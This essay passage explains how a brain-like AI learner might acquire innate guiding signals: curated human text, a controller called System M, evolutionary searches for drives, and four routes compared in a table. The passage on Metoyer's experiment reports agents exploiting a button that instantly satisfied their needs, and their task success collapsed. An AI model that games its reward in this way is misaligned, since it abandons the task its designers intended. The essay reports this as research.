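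If this rejoinder is right, capable systems still depend on selection, but the selection doesn't have to happen inside the learner or use any knowledge of the brain. A builder with enough good text can rely on the interests of the people who wrote it. Innate signals from those people's brainstems shaped the text, even though no engineer studied the signals. To measure how much human selection matters, one could train a model on video and sound from cameras that nobody had aimed, then compare it with a model trained on an equal amount of material that people had chosen.

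The evidence also transfers imperfectly to a brain-like system. A language model that learns to predict what people write in a given situation also learns to write it, because it writes by predicting. A person can predict what a colleague will say without wanting to say it. A learner that kept prediction and action separate, as Byrnes thinks the brain does, could study well-chosen text and still need some reward before it acted on what it had learned. Good data could replace the signals that direct a baby's attention to people, but not necessarily the ones that make a baby want something.

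Some researchers doubt that language models will lead to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's best-known AI scientist, has said that making them larger will not be enough to reach human level, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Byrnes also expects a more brain-like design to be necessary. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that if language models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little to offer AI safety. In that case, nobody would need the cortical algorithm to build a generally intelligent machine, and the question of which innate signals it requires would matter mainly to biologists.

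### Moving the engineers' work inside the machine

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a way to make the human help unnecessary. They argue that current AI has "outsourced" learning to human experts, who collect and filter the data, decide which kind of training comes first, check the results and adjust the recipe. A child does all of this without a team of engineers. After its release, a model learns essentially nothing more from its own experience.

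The design has three parts. System A learns by observing, for example by predicting what will happen next in a video. System B learns by acting and seeing whether it gets closer to a goal. System B can fetch informative experience for System A, whose predictions can make it easier for System B to plan. System M, the controller, sets when each learns and from what.

System M receives a few simple signals and uses them to open and close the routes along which data travels, much as the thalamus helps control which signals reach the cortex. It doesn't process images or sounds itself. Some of its input signals reflect the state of learning, such as a large prediction error or high uncertainty. Others come from the body, such as hunger or pain. The rest come from built-in detectors for things that matter to the species, including faces, voices, a direct gaze and objects that rush towards the viewer.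 Depending on what it receives, System M might direct attention, raise the rate of learning, or switch from acting to replaying memories.

Dupoux and colleagues describe infants' preference for faces and voices as "hardwired data curation", like the curation engineers do for a language model. They argue that a learner that passively absorbs whatever arrives needs this curation because it may otherwise learn nothing useful from noisy or irrelevant data. They also think most of the innate signals are easy to compute. The preference for faces, in their view, amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. If so, a programmer could write the face detector in an afternoon, but deciding how it should affect the rest of the system would be harder.

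The proposal is only a sketch. It doesn't specify which signals System M should use or which routes it should control, and its forecast in March 2026 was that broad, fully autonomous learning was probably decades away. That forecast covers machines that manage their own education, so machines that people educate may become very capable much sooner. The paper also raises the concern that models trained on text cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge. Such models have since produced new mathematical proofs, which answers the concern at least in a field where a computer can check the result.

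### Letting a search find the signals

Dupoux and colleagues suggest that builders could leave the contents of System M to a process like evolution. It would work as follows:

1. A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of a genome. It specifies System M and the starting state of Systems A and B.
2. The machine lives through a simulated life. Systems A and B learn from experience, while System M stays fixed.
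3. At the end of the life, a fitness function gives the machine a score.
4. The search alters φ in a way that should improve the score, and another life begins.

People would write only the fitness function and the simulated worlds. If an interest in voices helped machines score well, the search could find it even if nobody knew that babies have one or where in the brain it comes from. Marblestone made a similar point to Patel, that evolution needed no foresight to produce the brain's reward functions.

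The search would take a lot of computation because each whole life provides just one score. Dupoux and colleagues expect such a search to need millions of lives, each with millions of experiences. If a machine needed two years of experience and the simulation ran 1,000 times faster than real time, one life would take about 17.5 hours, and a million lives would take about 2,000 years on one computer. Two thousand computers could finish in a year if all the lives could run in parallel, but each generation depends on the scores of the last.

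The simulated world might be harder to provide than the computers. A search will produce an interest in speech only if the world contains speakers who are worth listening to. Builders could use language models to play the parents and teachers, but the learner would then again get its human selection from text, though indirectly.

Searches for innate drives do work on a very small scale. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used simple grid worlds where an agent had to find keys, open doors and pick things up. The agent had four "needs", each satisfied by one kind of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or changing the state of a door or box. For each need, the search had to set its importance, how much one event relieved it, and how quickly it returned, which made twelve numbers in all. The search used 1,560 training runs of about two million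 steps each, or roughly three billion steps in total.

Metoyer then compared the winning set of drives with other rewards, both on the tasks used in the search and on a task that was not. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher.

| Reward added to the task | New task | One of the search's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.003 |
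| Novelty alone | 0.064 | 0.006 |
| Drives found by the search | 0.457 | 0.349 |
| Drives designed by hand | 0.768 | 0.073 |

The searched drives clearly helped on the new task, which the agents otherwise hardly learned. The hand-designed drives did even better there because Metoyer had designed them to respond to picking up a key and opening the locked door, and to ignore other objects and doors. All 20 agents with hand-designed drives solved the task reliably, compared with 4 of the 20 with searched drives. One of the hand-designed needs also kept returning, which may have helped. On the other task, where the hand-designed drives used only general events, they did much worse than the searched ones. Hand design can apparently beat a search when the designer knows exactly what to reward, but a search may work better otherwise.

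On the two tasks used for the search, random guessing found drives that did about as well. Metoyer suspects that only four yes-or-no choices mattered, in which case about one guess in 16 would get them all right. Finding a reward with 20 such choices would take about a million guesses, so random guessing would soon become impractical as the list of drives grew.

The search also gave no protection against a problem missing from its simulated worlds, because a search can select against a bad outcome only if that outcome occurs in them. Metoyer added a button that instantly satisfied all the agent's needs and retrained agents with the same drives. Their average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 for agents with no innate drives in separate runs.

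A search has more to determine if drives change with age. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the best way to vary the strength of three drives during training. The best schedule improved average performance by about 11% on one grid task, but most of the searched schedules were less reliable on another. A search that could discover when to turn a drive off would be useful, but this result is only a modest step toward one.

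Programmers can shorten a search by starting it from better guesses. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), a language model proposed formulas for rewarding an agent that learns by copying an expert. The researchers tested 200 of them in three hours on a miniature version of Space Invaders, and the best improved on the strongest existing method by 12.5%. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) also trains the program that makes the proposals, so that it learns from earlier trials. These searches are fast partly because the agents' lifetimes are short and partly because the language model already contains a great deal of information about what people try to reward.

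In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and use automatic searches to choose its settings. That division of work would suit the builder in this case, who already has a cortical algorithm and lacks only the signals that guide it.

### Four routes to the signals

A builder could get the signals by copying innate circuits, specifying what those circuits do, choosing the learner's data, or running a search. Each route requires different knowledge.

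| Route | What the builder must know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the circuits | How the cells connect, how they respond, and where their signals go | Nobody has traced most of these circuits |
| Specify the function | What each signal detects and how it changes learning | The builder may leave one out, or write a reward the learner can exploit |
| Curate the data | Which experiences make a learner capable | People have to keep choosing, and data may not give the learner a reason to act |
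| Search automatically | How to score a finished learner, and what its world must contain | The search may need millions of simulated lives |

Specifying the function is the obvious choice for signals whose job researchers already understand, such as acetylcholine and retinal waves, which are both simple to imitate. Curiosity is a harder case. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the existing general-purpose rewards each fail in a characteristic way, although some may make up for one another's weaknesses.

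Orienting signals mainly affect what a baby sees and hears, so curating data is a good substitute for them. A builder who curates data has to know the subject to be learned but almost nothing about the brain. Curation works less well for a robot that has to explore a house by itself, since nobody can choose every view in advance. The robot's builder would probably want to build in a preference for people and use a search to tune it.

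Copying the innate circuits is the only route that doesn't require the builder to understand what a signal is for or to recognise a good learner, but it requires by far the most knowledge of neuroscience. A wiring diagram would not be enough, because the same connections can have different effects depending on the chemicals the cells release. The builder would also have to separate the circuits that teach the cortex from those with other functions, such as controlling swallowing, which is hard to do without knowing what the circuits are for.

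Copying innate circuits makes more sense for someone who wants a machine with human motives. A programmer can write a speech detector without knowing how the brainstem detects speech, but nobody can yet write down the rule that makes a person feel guilt or compassion. Byrnes puts these social instincts outside Category A, so a machine could become capable without them. He studies the circuits behind them because he doubts that a machine without these instincts would treat people well.
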